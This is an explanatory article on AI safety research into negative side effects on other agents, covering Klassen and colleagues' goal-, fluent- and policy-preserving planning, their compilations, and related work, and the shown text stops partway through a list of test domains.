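# Side effects on other agents: considerate planning and blame in multi-agent systems

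## Incomplete objectives and the others who share the environment

A cook in a shared kitchen takes ingredients from the fridge, makes a salad and leaves without closing the fridge door. The rest of the food spoils, and the next cook cannot make dinner. AI safety researchers call this kind of damage a side effect, meaning a change that an agent causes while pursuing its objective but that is not part of the objective. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Since 2021 a few research groups, mainly at Toronto, Oregon State and Massachusetts Amherst, have measured side effects by the harm to other agents in the same environment, who may no longer be able to do something they could do before.

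The kitchen comes from a small simulation in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent in it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to the numerical reward that follows. The agent lost one point per step until its salad was ready, and nothing else affected its reward. Closing the fridge takes a step, so the trained agent left it open, and the next agent to use the kitchen could not complete its task. When the researchers added the next agent's prospects to the reward, the first agent took the extra step and closed the door. This is a toy example built to produce this outcome, but it shows that the fault lies in what the first agent's objective left out.

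Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading them around the house, and another in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. They trace such accidents to gaps in what a system knows about its surroundings. The Florida vacuum cleaner, for example, did not recognise what it was driving through. The fault in the kitchen is slightly different, because a cook can understand what an open door does to lettuce and still have no reason, within the task as it stands, to close it. Most of the work on other agents deals with gaps of this kind, in the objective.

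### The problem of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists negative side effects first among five practical research problems about accidents. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still damage the electrical sockets, the walls or anything else the designer didn't think to include.

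An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so a system that optimises it may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Designers usually want the system to do the task while respecting common-sense constraints that they have not written down. Amodei and colleagues also suggested that unplanned changes are likely to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer and disruptions tend to move the world away from that state.

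An obvious remedy is to penalise change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes several versions and a problem with each. A robot penalised for every difference between the present state and the initial one will also resist changes from other sources, including other agents. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing avoids this, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. A third version penalises the robot's influence, measured in bits by how precisely its actions can control what happens next. This measure ignores scale, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit. A year later, most approaches still used the do-nothing comparison, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that includes a box-pushing puzzle for irreversible side effects.

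The later work builds on a remark that Amodei and colleagues made among these proposals. They wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. In their words, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, the real goal is an agent that understands all the other agents around it, including humans, and does not harm their interests. They thought practical systems of that kind were still a long way off.

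### Harm as something others can no longer do

The same side effect can help one agent and harm others. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, imagine a home with several people and robots, in which one robot finishes a job and keeps the screwdriver. This may suit the robot, which has the tool at hand for its next job, but it is bad for everyone else who needs a screwdriver. Counting changed facts cannot reveal this difference, because there is only one physical change. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, made a similar point with a traffic jam, which matters a great deal to commuters who are running late and hardly at all to anyone else.

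The measure therefore has to refer to the agents affected. A complete account of their preferences would suffice, but designers who had one could have written it into the objective. Considering what others are *able* to do requires less information. Fresh food, for example, will probably help the next cook whatever they plan to make. Klassen and colleagues therefore look for goals that another agent could have reached before and cannot reach afterwards, and for plans that used to work and no longer do. These definitions apply to any environment that can be described as a planning problem, without a list of objects to protect, such as vases. Alamdari and colleagues, working in reinforcement learning, count side effects as negative when they impede the future wellbeing or agency of others.

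This choice has drawbacks. The acting agent (the one whose plan or policy is being chosen) now needs some idea of what the others who share its environment might want to do, since almost any action prevents someone from doing something. Some harms also leave people's abilities intact. A pedestrian drenched by a passing car can still walk home, so a test of whether goals remain reachable will miss the harm unless staying dry is one of the listed goals. Measuring *how well* others can expect to do detects more harms than checking whether they can succeed at all, but it still misses the drenching unless the measure accounts for staying dry.

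### Two formalisms

Those two kinds of measure correspond roughly to two ways of writing the problem down. Reinforcement learning uses the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world with some randomness in it. The model has five parts:

- a finite set of states S;
- a finite set of actions A;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
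- a reward function r(s, a, s′), which attaches a number to each such step;
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. Its value function is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a given state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], starting in s and following π.

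An optimal policy maximizes this value in every state. A reinforcement-learning agent does not know T and r in advance, so it searches for such a policy by learning from experience.

Nothing in the formula requires V to belong to the agent whose behaviour is up for choice, and this is what makes it useful for side effects. Suppose the next cook loses one point per step, needs five steps to make dinner, and has a discount factor of 0.9. In a kitchen with fresh food the value of the situation to that cook is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about −4.1. If the food has spoiled, dinner never arrives, the penalties never stop, and the value is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The open door therefore costs the next cook about 5.9 points, while closing it would have cost the first cook at most one. (Without discounting, as in the original kitchen experiment, the next cook's loss is infinite.)

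Symbolic planning mostly does not use such numbers. In STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems, fluents are propositions that can be true or false, and a state s is the set of fluents that are true, with all others false. A planning problem ⟨F, I, A, G⟩ consists of the available fluents F, the initial state I, the actions A, and the goal G, which is a set of fluents that must be true at the end. Each action a has preconditions Pre(a), which must hold before an agent can perform it, an add list Add(a) of the fluents it makes true, and a delete list Del(a) of the fluents it makes false. If Pre(a) ⊆ s, performing a in s leads to the state (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state that contains G.

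The screwdriver fits into three fluents and three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the screwdriver | tool-on-bench | robot-has-tool | tool-on-bench |
| put up the shelf | robot-has-tool | shelf-up | none |
| return the screwdriver | robot-has-tool | tool-on-bench | robot-has-tool |

At the start only *tool-on-bench* is true, and the goal is *shelf-up*. The shortest plan is to take the screwdriver and put up the shelf, which ends in the state {robot-has-tool, shelf-up}. Suppose a second agent wants to tighten a hinge and can take the screwdriver only when *tool-on-bench* is true. The second agent could have reached its goal from the initial state but no longer can. Klassen and colleagues call this a goal side effect. Returning the screwdriver would repair it and would take one more action, but nothing in ⟨F, I, A, G⟩ favours the longer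 plan, so a planner that prefers short plans will stop after two actions.

STRIPS assumes that an action changes only what its lists mention. This assumption answers the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, which is how to describe actions without also listing everything they leave unchanged. Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, regard incomplete objectives as a related difficulty. Both problems require someone to fill in sensibly what a description leaves unstated, and a preference for little change is a natural first answer to both. Klassen and McIlraith also point out a limit of their approach that better definitions would not remove. If the designer left the vase out of the objective, they may well have left out any fluent for a broken vase too, and then the planner cannot represent the damage.

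### Who acts, and when

How hard it is to account for side effects on other agents depends on the order in which the agents act. In the simplest arrangement, the acting agent finishes before anyone else gets a turn. Klassen and McIlraith compare this to roommates who each cook dinner alone, knowing that any of them may use the kitchen next. Harm is then easy to identify by comparing what the others could do before the acting agent started with what they can do after it stops. In the kitchen simulation, Alamdari and colleagues also assume that the others follow fixed policies and that the acting agent can neither control them nor offer them incentives.

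When agents act simultaneously on separate tasks, comparing the state before and after can miss harms that occur in between. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. Even if the agent returns the tool by evening, the others have spent the day waiting. Klassen and McIlraith describe a similar case in which someone leaves the house door open while out shopping and locks it on returning. The final state is fine, but for an hour anyone could have walked in. Alamdari and colleagues keep the simultaneous case manageable by again holding the other agents' policies fixed, so that the acting agent can treat the others as part of a less predictable environment. This approach still treats one agent as the source of the harm, and it does not settle what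 to do about joint side effects, which are harms that several agents produce together and that none, or almost none, of them would produce alone.

A large related field studies agents that learn to cooperate, often for a shared reward. Klassen and colleagues deliberately avoid multi-agent planning. Their acting agent neither assumes that the others are cooperative nor negotiates with them. It has its own goal and uses the freedom left by an incomplete objective to avoid interfering with them. Research on side effects on other agents covers the sequential and simultaneous arrangements, not learning to cooperate.

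### The main works from 2019 to 2025

Turner's series *Reframing Impact* (2019) informally discusses how an AI system affects other agents' attainable utility, meaning how well they can still expect to achieve their goals. One instalment, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), argues the claim in its title. In the comments under another, *Attainable Utility Theory* (2019), Turner complained that almost no earlier writing on impact had even acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. Nevertheless, the formal measures of 2019 and 2020 by Krakovna, Turner and their co-authors were based on the acting agent's own future abilities.

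The Toronto group extended research on side effects to other agents in 2021. *Be Considerate* appeared as a preprint in June, and two workshop papers followed that year, one by Klassen and McIlraith on planning and one by Alamdari and colleagues on reinforcement learning. Both workshop papers credit Turner with the informal version of the idea. In 2022 the planning work appeared at AAAI and the reinforcement learning work at AAMAS, both major conferences. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith then extended the approach to epistemic side effects, which are effects on what others know or believe, in a 2022 workshop paper and a 2023 conference paper. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) brought the considerate approach to the debate on how AI systems should serve people whose values differ. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025),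 which cites the epistemic papers, combines consideration for others with theory of mind, the capacity to model what others think and want.

A 2025 robotics paper addresses joint side effects and how to divide the blame for them among the robots involved. The experiments behind all of these proposals are small. They use gridworlds (simulated floors of a few dozen squares), standard planning benchmarks, and one pair of mobile robots.

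## Lost goals and blocked plans: side effects defined in symbolic planning

For most of the history of symbolic planning, the same people wrote the model and the goal, and the model covered only the effects that mattered for the task. Side effects seldom came up because the planner had no fluents for them. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect this to change as programs learn planning models from data. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know all its fluents, or may expect the planner to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would. But a learned model with a large vocabulary may also include side effects that this person forgot, such as an oil slick, and a planner can try to avoid the effects it can represent.

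A planner needs a rule for which changes to avoid. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues define three kinds of side effects, and each definition requires more information about other agents than the one before. Fluent side effects require no such information, goal side effects require a list of the agents' possible goals, and policy side effects also require the agents' ways of pursuing those goals.

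### Changed facts

Let p be a plan of the acting agent, and let δ(s, p) be the state that results from performing p in state s. In STRIPS, the general notion of a side effect becomes the fluent side effect:

- a fluent f is a fluent side effect of p if f ∈ δ(I, p) but f ∉ I and f ∉ G;
- the negation ¬f is a fluent side effect of p if f ∈ I but f ∉ δ(I, p).

A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects.

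In the screwdriver problem, the two-action plan has two fluent side effects, *robot-has-tool* and ¬*tool-on-bench*, even though only one object has moved. The plan that returns the screwdriver has none, so here the fluent-preserving plan is also the considerate one. But the count depends on how the modeller described the world. With an extra fluent for an empty hook above the bench, the same missing screwdriver would count three times.

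The two halves of the definition also differ, because a STRIPS goal can list only facts that should be true. Suppose a cleaning robot has the goal *floor-clean*, and its mopping action also deletes *floor-dirty*. Deleting *floor-dirty* then counts as a side effect, even though the owner wanted it.

Counting fluents is one way to measure the distance between the initial and final states. Klassen and colleagues allow any distance function, including one that gives a broken vase more weight than a moved chair. Amodei and colleagues had criticised the naive approach of minimising such a distance, because it makes a robot resist changes from other sources. Their criticism applies less to classical planning, which assumes that only the acting agent changes anything.

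All of this concerns the state at the end of the plan, but Klassen and McIlraith also defined a version for harms along the way. It adds up how far each state the plan passes through is from the initial state, so an unlocked front door adds more to the total the longer it stays unlocked. They also separate side effects that every plan for the goal must cause at some point from those that a different plan could avoid. Any plan for putting up the shelf makes *robot-has-tool* true for a while, but only some plans leave it true. Unavoidable effects are landmarks, a planning term for conditions that hold at some point in every solution, and many planners already compute landmarks to speed up their search. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that if an unavoidable effect is dangerous, it may be better not to pursue the goal at all.

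### Goals that another agent can no longer reach

To pick out the changes that harm someone, Klassen and colleagues divide the actions in the model among the agents. Agent 1 is the acting agent, and Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i. A goal G′ is *achievable* by agent i in state s if some sequence of actions from Aᵢ leads from s to a state that contains G′. The sequence may be empty, so a goal that someone else has already fulfilled counts as achievable. A plan p has a goal side effect on agent i with respect to G′ if

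- G′ is achievable by agent i in the initial state I, and
- G′ is not achievable by agent i in δ(I, p).

With a long enough list of conceivable goals, almost every plan has goal side effects, so the acting agent needs a finite list H to work from. Each entry is a pair (G′, i) of a goal and an agent who could achieve it at the start, and each pair has a weight w(G′, i). The goal side effect score of a plan is the total weight of the goals that it puts out of reach:

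score(p) = Σ w(G′, i), summed over the pairs in H for which i cannot achieve G′ in δ(I, p).

A plan is goal-preserving if it achieves the acting agent's own goal and no other plan that achieves it has a lower score. Despite the name, a goal-preserving plan may still make most of the goals on the list unachievable if every alternative does worse.

Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with their Canadian wildlife domain, a small grid with walls in which a robot truck has to drive to a factory. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or a piece of wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The list H contains these three goals, each with weight 1.

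If the truck takes the direct route, the oil traps both animals. This plan has a goal side effect with respect to any goal that requires either animal to move, and its score is 3, the highest possible for this list. Counting fluents is little help here, because cleaning a cell that no animal would ever cross lowers the count by as much as cleaning a cell on the beaver's only path. In the researchers' test, an ordinary planner's plan had 17 fluent side effects, and the fluent-preserving plan had 13 but still blocked all three goals.

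The truck can also clean up to three cells after passing through them, but keeping all three goals reachable would require cleaning four. By cleaning three, it can let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, which leaves only the wood out of reach and gives a score of 1. It can also get a score of 1 by keeping both of the beaver's goals reachable but not the raccoon's.

### What the weights mean

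Klassen and colleagues interpret the weights in two ways. In the first, w(G′, i) is the probability that agent i will act next and will want G′. The model is deterministic, so the acting agent is uncertain only about who will act next and what they will want. If H includes every possibility, the score is the probability that the plan will make the next agent's goal unreachable. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that an agent could often estimate the probabilities from experience, since many goals recur. For example, a visitor to a library will probably want to borrow a book.

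The truck's two cleaning plans tie when the weights are equal, but probabilities can break the tie. Suppose the next animal to move is the raccoon with probability 1/2, the beaver heading to the tree with probability 1/4, or the beaver heading to the wood with probability 1/4. Cleaning only for the beaver has a 1/2 chance of thwarting the next animal. Cleaning for both animals loses only the wood, which reduces the chance to 1/4.

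In the second reading, the weight expresses how important it is to keep an option open, even one that nobody is likely to use. Klassen and colleagues describe this as preserving other agents' freedom to choose. The two readings can disagree. For example, suppose a delivery robot has to leave a crate in front of either a photocopier that people use all day or a fire exit that they may never use. The robot should block the exit if the weights are probabilities, but the photocopier if they express importance. Klassen and colleagues present both readings without choosing between them. A designer could also weight each goal by its probability multiplied by the importance of being able to reach it, making the score an expected loss.

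Under either reading, the weights are added together, so two minor goals with weight 1 each outweigh a major one with weight 1.5, whoever they belong to.

### Plans and policies that no longer work

When the truck cleans for both animals, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by the path it would have taken before. This may also harm the raccoon, because finding a new path takes effort, and if it doesn't know about the oil, it may set out on the old path and fail.

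The policy side effect covers such cases. A partial policy π for agent i assigns an action from Aᵢ to some or all states. The policy can achieve a goal from a state if following it for zero or more steps leads to the goal. A plan p has a policy side effect on agent i, with respect to π and G′, if π can achieve G′ from the initial state but not from δ(I, p). The policy side effect score is again a weighted sum, now over a list of goals paired with policies. A policy-preserving plan has the lowest score among the plans that achieve the acting agent's own goal.

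The earlier version by Klassen and McIlraith used fixed plans instead, and tested whether exactly the same sequence of actions would still work. This test is sometimes too strict. Suppose a visitor plans to unlock a door and walk through it, and unlocking requires the door to be locked. If the acting agent leaves the door unlocked, the visitor's plan fails at the first step, although getting in has become easier. The 2022 paper avoids this by deriving a policy from the plan. In each state, the policy selects the last action in the plan from which the remaining actions lead to the goal, so the visitor skips the unlocking and walks through. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, proved that such a policy can reach its goal exactly when some tail end of the original plan still leads there, or when the goal is already true.

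If each of the three wildlife goals comes with one policy, and all weights are 1, the truck's options compare as follows:

| What the truck cleans | Goals still reachable | Goal side effect score | Policy side effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (direct route) | none | 3 | 3 |
| cells that help both animals | tree, fountain | 1 | 2 |
| cells that help only the beaver | tree, wood | 1 | 1 |

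Cleaning for both animals deprives the beaver of the wood and the raccoon of its old path, so it scores 2. The policy-preserving choice is to clean for the beaver alone, which leaves the raccoon with nothing. Neither score depends on how the losses are spread among the agents, unless the designer builds this into the weights.

Every goal side effect comes with policy side effects. Suppose agent i had a policy that could reach G′ from the initial state. Following that policy from any state produces a sequence of i's own actions, so if no such sequence leads to G′ after the acting agent's plan, the policy fails. A policy side effect can occur without a goal side effect, as the raccoon example shows, because blocking one path to a goal can leave another open.

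This relation does not always hold for the scores, which may use different lists. If the list of policies includes none for the wood, a plan can put the wood out of reach without raising the policy score. When each goal has one policy and the weights are equal, as in the table, the policy score is never below the goal score.

### Hard cases

The definitions give a yes or no for each goal, but many real losses are partial. Suppose the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but only by a path ten times as long. There is no goal side effect, because the goal is still achievable. If the raccoon's old policy fails, there is a policy side effect, which would count the same if the new path were only one cell longer.

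Klassen and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding a measure of quality, such as action costs or reward, so that a plan has a negative side effect if it makes another agent's later success worse. They do not work this out, but one natural version is straightforward. Let cᵢ(G′, s) be the cost of agent i's cheapest plan for G′ from state s, and infinity if there is none. The harm is then the increase

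cᵢ(G′, δ(I, p)) − cᵢ(G′, I),

or zero if the cost has fallen. A goal side effect is the special case in which the increase is infinite. In their slides for the AAAI talk, Klassen and colleagues list higher costs for others as future work. Alamdari and colleagues measure such partial losses in reinforcement learning, where value functions already come in degrees.

The score similarly leaves out the acting agent's own costs. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest score regardless of its length, so by this measure the truck should drive a thousand extra cells to save one goal with a weight of 0.001. The slides also leave the trade-off between a plan's cost and its side effects to future work.

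An action can also leave another agent able to reach either of two goals but no longer both. For example, a fridge contains two eggs, and a roommate may want to make an omelette and may want to bake a small cake, each of which takes one egg. If the acting agent eats an egg, the score is 0 because the roommate can still make either dish, even though the roommate can no longer make both.

For a single agent, the designer can repair this by adding the combined goal {omelette-made, cake-made} to the list, although the number of combinations doubles with every further goal. This does not work if the omelette and the cake belong to two different roommates, because a goal counts as achievable only if *one* agent can achieve it alone. Klassen and colleagues call their treatment "somewhat myopic" because it considers only the next goal someone pursues. According to the slides, it also ignores effects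 that the other agents may have on each other. The omission is harmless if the acting agent is concerned only with whoever comes next, as in the probability reading, but it matters more when a robot shares a kitchen with the same people for years.

A goal that was out of reach from the start cannot produce a goal side effect. This is sensible when the acting agent had nothing to do with the obstacle, but it also excludes goals that people can only achieve together. Suppose two people can move a heavy cupboard together but not alone. A robot that bolts the cupboard to the floor causes no goal side effect on either of them, since neither could have moved it with their own actions alone.

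The same condition means that the acting agent gets no credit for making new goals achievable. The formula would give that credit if the list H could also include goals that are out of reach at the start, because a plan that made one of them achievable would then have a lower score than a plan that did not. Klassen and McIlraith write that definitions of positive side effects could largely mirror those of negative ones, but they do not develop the idea.

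Harmful goals pose a different problem. If a burglar's goal of getting into the house has a positive weight, locking the front door counts against the acting agent. The paper does not discuss harmful goals, but its definitions offer two ways to handle them. The designer can leave the burglar off the list, so that the acting agent is indifferent to the burglar's success. Or the designer can give the burglar's goal a negative weight, since the definition allows any real number, and then blocking that goal lowers the score. The paper's method of computing plans would not handle negative weights correctly, however, because it lets the planner collect a goal's weight whether or not the goal is blocked. Leaving the burglar out may not be enough when a legitimate goal needs the same conditions. If a neighbour who waters the plants is on the list and needs the door unlocked, the acting agent has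 a reason to leave it unlocked, which also lets the burglar in.

All of these scores also depend on which goals the list omits. In their ethical statement, Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot acting to preserve the listed goals could disrupt the environment further and prevent others from achieving unlisted goals. In the wildlife example, a truck could lower its score by detouring through the den of a fox the designer had not thought of.

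Finally, the definitions compare only plans that achieve the acting agent's own goal, so declining the task is not an option. Even if every such plan ruins all the other agents' goals, the least damaging one still counts as goal-preserving.

### Related ideas in planning

Refusal is part of an older proposal. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, were concerned with agents that follow orders and cause damage on the way, such as a robot that fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller in the middle of the highway. They introduced two kinds of constraint for planners:

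- *dont-disturb(C)* forbids every action in a plan from making condition C false wherever it was true at the start;
- *restore(C)* requires C to be true again at the end of the plan wherever it was true at the start, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

The first constraint overrides the user's orders. If it protects files that have no backup on tape, and a program can free up disk space only by deleting such files, the program must refuse. The user's goal takes priority over the second constraint, so the program may leave a file uncompressed if there is no other way to achieve the goal.

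Like Klassen and colleagues, Weld and Etzioni use the initial state as the reference point. A plan that satisfied *restore* for every fluent and every negated fluent would have no fluent side effects. But their constraints protect conditions that a person has listed, whether or not anyone needs them, and do not refer to what other agents can do. They also discuss having an agent clean up after other users, which they see as difficult because the agent has no representation of those users' goals. It might tidy away something that a person is still working on. They chose constraints over scores partly to reduce computation, since a planner searching for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while a planner with constraints can stop at the first one that satisfies them.

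A social law restricts all the agents in an environment. A designer forbids certain actions in advance so that the agents can plan separately without colliding or having to negotiate. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, trace the idea to work by Shoham and Tennenholtz in the early 1990s. The law must not be too strict. If cars may enter a junction only when the crossing road is free, there will be no accidents, but two cars that arrive together may wait for each other forever. Giving one road the right of way solves this.

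Karpas and colleagues call a law *robust* for rational agents if every agent achieves its goal no matter which individually valid plans the agents choose or how a scheduler interleaves their actions. A stronger version requires each agent to succeed even if all the others try to obstruct it. In *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020) search for a robust law automatically. Their program adds prohibitions on actions one at a time until no conflict is possible, and rejects any set that leaves some agent unable to reach its goal.

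A robust social law prevents the side effect of one agent's plan blocking another's. With two agents, one possible schedule lets the first finish its plan before the second begins. The second agent's plan must still work under that schedule, so the first agent's plan cannot have blocked it. The law must also hold for every schedule in which the agents alternate, and it requires that the second agent not undo the first one's goal. However, a social law needs someone with authority over all the agents, while a goal-preserving planner governs only its own behaviour. The planner minimises harm, whereas a robust law guarantees that there is none.

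Klassen and colleagues also point to the planning problem studied in *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020), in which an observer acts to find out which of several possible goals another agent has. The observer's plan is *non-intervening* if it blocks none of the other agent's plans for any of those goals. This condition is all-or-nothing and has no weights, so it cannot rank two observer plans that both interfere.

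Freedman and Zilberstein (2017) come closer in their aims. Klassen and McIlraith describe Freedman and Zilberstein's independent interaction as a setting in which one agent has a personal goal and should avoid preventing another from accomplishing her own task. In the formal version, however, the agents act in parallel to achieve both the first agent's goal and everything the second is sufficiently likely to want. Klassen and colleagues note that this sometimes requires the first agent to help actively. Being considerate in Klassen and colleagues' sense never requires such help, since the truck only has to leave the beaver a path to the tree, not bring it the wood. Freedman and Zilberstein's work also relates to *helpfulness*, which measures the benefit an agent provides by how far it can reduce the cost of a team's plan, and so assumes that there is a team.

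Stackelberg planning, which Speicher and colleagues introduced in 2018, reverses the aim. As in the roommates' kitchen, one agent acts first, but this leader looks for low-cost actions that make the follower's best plan as costly as possible. The measure is finer than the goal side effect score because it captures a tenfold increase in the follower's cost as well as a complete block. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance in their ethical statement and warn that someone could use techniques like theirs to give an agent a plan that achieves its goal while deliberately restricting what others can do afterwards.

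## Computing plans that keep other agents' goals reachable

A side effect score can compare two plans, but even a small problem has far too many plans to score one by one. Klassen and colleagues instead rewrite the planning problem so that its lowest-cost solution contains the least harmful plan for the original problem. They then run an existing planner that minimises the total cost of its actions. Planning researchers call this kind of rewriting a compilation. The compilations for the three kinds of side effect share a basic design, in which the acting agent first reaches its goal and extra bookkeeping actions then add a cost for each loss.

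### A price on changed facts

The design comes from work on soft goals, which are optional goals that add to a plan's value. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, consider problems in which the value of a plan is the total utility of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. Researchers had built special planners for such problems, which had a separate track in the International Planning Competition, but Keyder and Geffner showed that ordinary planners can solve them. For each soft goal p, they add a compulsory goal that the planner can meet in two ways. The action *collect(p)* has zero cost but requires p to be true, while *forgo(p)* has a cost equal to the utility of p. The cost of a plan extended in this way equals the total utility of all the soft goals minus the value of the original plan. That total is the same for every plan, so the extended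 plan with the lowest cost contains the most valuable original plan. On 180 problems from the 2008 competition, the best ordinary planner they tried solved 78 in the rewritten form, and the best special planner solved 71 in the original form.

In the fluent-preserving compilation, the soft goals are that every fluent outside the goal G should keep its initial truth value. Klassen and colleagues add an action called *end*, which requires G to be true and switches off all the original actions. The planner must then account for each fluent f outside G with one of two actions:

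- ✓f is free and requires f to have the same truth value as at the start;
- ×f costs 1 and requires the truth value of f to have changed.

Everything else has zero cost, so the total cost is the number of fluent side effects. In the screwdriver problem, a robot that takes the screwdriver, puts up the shelf and stops must use ×f for both *tool-on-bench* and *robot-has-tool*, at a cost of 2. If it returns the screwdriver before *end*, both fluents return to their original values and the cost is 0. The planner therefore picks the longer plan, which it would not prefer without these costs.

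The bookkeeping also makes the search harder. With ten fluents, the planner can do the checks in more than 3.6 million orders, all with the same cost. Keyder and Geffner avoid this by fixing an arbitrary order, so that each check is available only after the one before it. Klassen and colleagues do the same in all three compilations.

### Letting the other agents try

To find out whether another agent can still reach a goal, the planner has to look for a plan for that agent as well. The goal-preserving compilation puts all these searches into a single problem. A solution has the following steps:

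1. The acting agent performs actions that achieve its own goal G.
2. An action called *clone* copies the truth value of every fluent into a second set of fluents and ends the acting agent's turn.
3. For a pair (G′, i) from the list H of other agents' possible goals, a *reset* action restores the copied state and gives agent i the turn.
4. Agent i performs any number of its own actions.
5. If G′ is now true, the planner can tick off the pair for free. It can also give up on the pair at any point in agent i's turn and pay the weight w(G′, i).
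6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the planner has dealt with every pair in H.

The acting agent carries out only the first step. The planner considers the rest hypothetically, and the other agents remain free to act differently.

Suppose that in the screwdriver problem, a second agent may want to use the screwdriver to tighten a hinge, and a third may want to use it to open a tin of paint. Each goal has weight 1. If the robot keeps the screwdriver, the planner has to give up on both goals, for a total penalty of 2. If the robot returns it, the planner can have the second agent take it and tighten the hinge. The reset then puts the screwdriver back on the bench so the third agent can open the tin, and the total penalty is 0.

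The resets keep one agent's attempt from interfering with the next. Because of them, the goal side effect score doesn't capture the conflict between the two roommates who both need the last egg. In the rehearsal, each roommate starts with the egg still in the fridge, so both succeed.

Because the actions themselves have zero cost, the planner does not favour short plans, either for the acting agent or for the others. An animal with a much longer path therefore still counts as unharmed. A fairly simple fix would be to give the other agents' actions in step 4 their normal costs. Each pair would then add to the total either the cost of agent i's cheapest remaining plan or the weight w(G′, i), whichever is less. Minimising this total would also minimise the increase in the other agents' costs, up to a cap for each goal.

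### Checking a known plan by regression

The policy-preserving compilation needs no rehearsal, because its list already contains a plan for each goal. The planner only has to check whether some tail end of that plan still works after the acting agent has finished. Klassen and colleagues do this with regression, an operation that works backwards from a goal through an action. For a set of facts φ that should hold after action a, the regression is the set of facts that must hold before it:

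R(φ, a) = (φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a), provided that a deletes nothing in φ.

The formula removes the facts the action makes true and adds the facts it requires. If the action deletes one of the wanted facts, the regression is undefined, because φ cannot hold right after the action.

Take a visitor who plans to unlock a door with the key under the mat and then walk in. Unlocking requires *door-locked* and *key-under-mat*, makes *door-unlocked* true and makes *door-locked* false. Walking in requires *door-unlocked* and makes *inside* true. Regression gives one condition for each tail end of the plan:

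| What remains of the visitor's plan | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| nothing | inside |
| walk in | door-unlocked |
| unlock, then walk in | door-locked, key-under-mat |

The compilation turns each row into a zero-cost bookkeeping action with that row's facts as preconditions. It also adds one action that has none of these preconditions but costs the weight of the visitor's goal. If the acting agent leaves the door unlocked, the second row applies and the cost is 0. If it locks the door and keeps the key, no row applies and the planner must use the action with the added cost. A plan with 20 steps produces 21 rows, but the program computes them before the search begins, so the planner only has to check them, which takes less work than finding a plan for the visitor.

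### What the theorems guarantee

For each compilation, Klassen and colleagues prove that in any optimal solution to the rewritten problem, the acting agent's actions up to *end* or *clone* form a plan with the lowest possible score for the original problem. They also prove that every plan with the lowest score is the beginning of some optimal solution to the rewritten problem.

The proofs, in Klassen and colleagues' technical appendix, have two parts. First, the cost of any solution to the rewritten problem is at least the score of the plan it begins with. Second, the planner can extend any plan for the original problem into a solution whose cost is at most the plan's score. The lowest cost therefore equals the lowest score. The first part also bounds a plan's score when the planner runs out of time before finding the lowest-cost solution. For example, if all weights are 1 and the best solution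 so far has a cost of 2, its plan puts at most two of the listed goals out of reach.

The goal-preserving theorem holds only if each agent on the list could reach its goal from the initial state. The policy-preserving theorem similarly requires every listed plan to work from the initial state. The compilations do not check this, so someone has to filter the list first. If an unreachable goal stays on the list, the planner pays for it unless the acting agent brings it within reach. The acting agent might then take a detour to help someone, or even block one agent's goal in order to open up two others. (The weights must not be negative either.)

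All of this applies to the model and may not hold in the real world. If the model wrongly specifies that an animal can cross an oily cell, the planner will find the best plan for a world in which oil does no harm.

### Results in four domains

Klassen and colleagues tested the compilations on the Canadian wildlife domain, where a truck leaks oil onto the animals' paths, and on three domains from the International Planning Competition. They adapted those three so that several agents could get in each other's way:

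- in zenotravel the agents are aircraft that carry passengers;
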